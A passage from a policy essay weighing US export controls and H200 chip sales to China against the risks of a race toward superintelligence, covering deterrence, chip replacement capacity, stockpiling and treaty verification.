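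Supporters of tighter controls can argue that the controls keep the American threat effective. If China needs longer to recover, Washington can discourage a dangerous project with a smaller attack, or perhaps with none. Harithas adds a longer-term argument. He expects a single frontier model to need millions of accelerators by 2030, and thinks China can't assemble that many from smuggled, weakened and domestic chips. China would then be unable to bid for dominance, and the United States would not need to deter it.

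Controls may also make an agreement easier to verify. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with a plan for preparing it, recommends keeping advanced chip production in a small group of countries and avoiding covert data centres. Inspectors could track chips from a few factories much more easily than from dozens. MIRI suggests moving MAIM's red line from AI research, which is hard to observe, to chip production or large concentrations of computing power. Such an agreement would work only if China accepted the limits, and it has little reason to do so if they apply mainly to China.

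The case against tighter controls is that they would make China more fearful without making the United States any more vulnerable. The harder it is for China to replace lost chips, the more reason it has to hide its clusters, and a wider gap in replacement capacity also gives it more reason to consider acting against Taiwan. Controls also push China to build its own supply of chipmaking tools and memory. If the Chinese memory maker CXMT succeeded, Washington would lose one of its few ways to slow China's replacement of destroyed accelerators without using force.

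Freer H200 sales would have a larger and faster effect, provided Beijing let the chips in. Sales of 750,000 a year would increase China's supply by more than half, and the gap between the two countries would widen more slowly. China would have less reason to fear sudden defeat. Its companies would also keep depending on American technology, so Beijing would have more to lose from an attack that ended the trade. These are good reasons to sell for someone who mainly fears a desperate Chinese first strike.

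Someone who mainly fears a Chinese bid for superintelligence has reasons to oppose H200 exports to China. H200s can train frontier models, and China could stockpile some as replacements. If it could import 3 million a year, an American threat against a single cluster would have almost no deterrent effect.

Washington would almost certainly end H200 sales to China after an attack, so imported H200s would add much more to what China could lose than to what it could replace, unless Beijing stockpiled some. Moderate sales without a large stockpile might make China more vulnerable while reducing its fear of falling behind. To know whether China was using the chips or stockpiling them, the United States would need to track them after delivery. The January 2026 rules don't prevent buyers from storing spare chips.

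Neither policy would make the United States easier to deter. To make vulnerability mutual, Washington would have to accept limits of its own, such as foreign inspection of its largest clusters or a cap on their size. *Against racing to AGI* also warns that any such regime is likely to be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms will keep reducing the number of accelerators a project needs. If a dangerous system needed only 100,000 accelerators instead of a million, an owner in either country could replace them much sooner, and a rival would have far more sites to watch.
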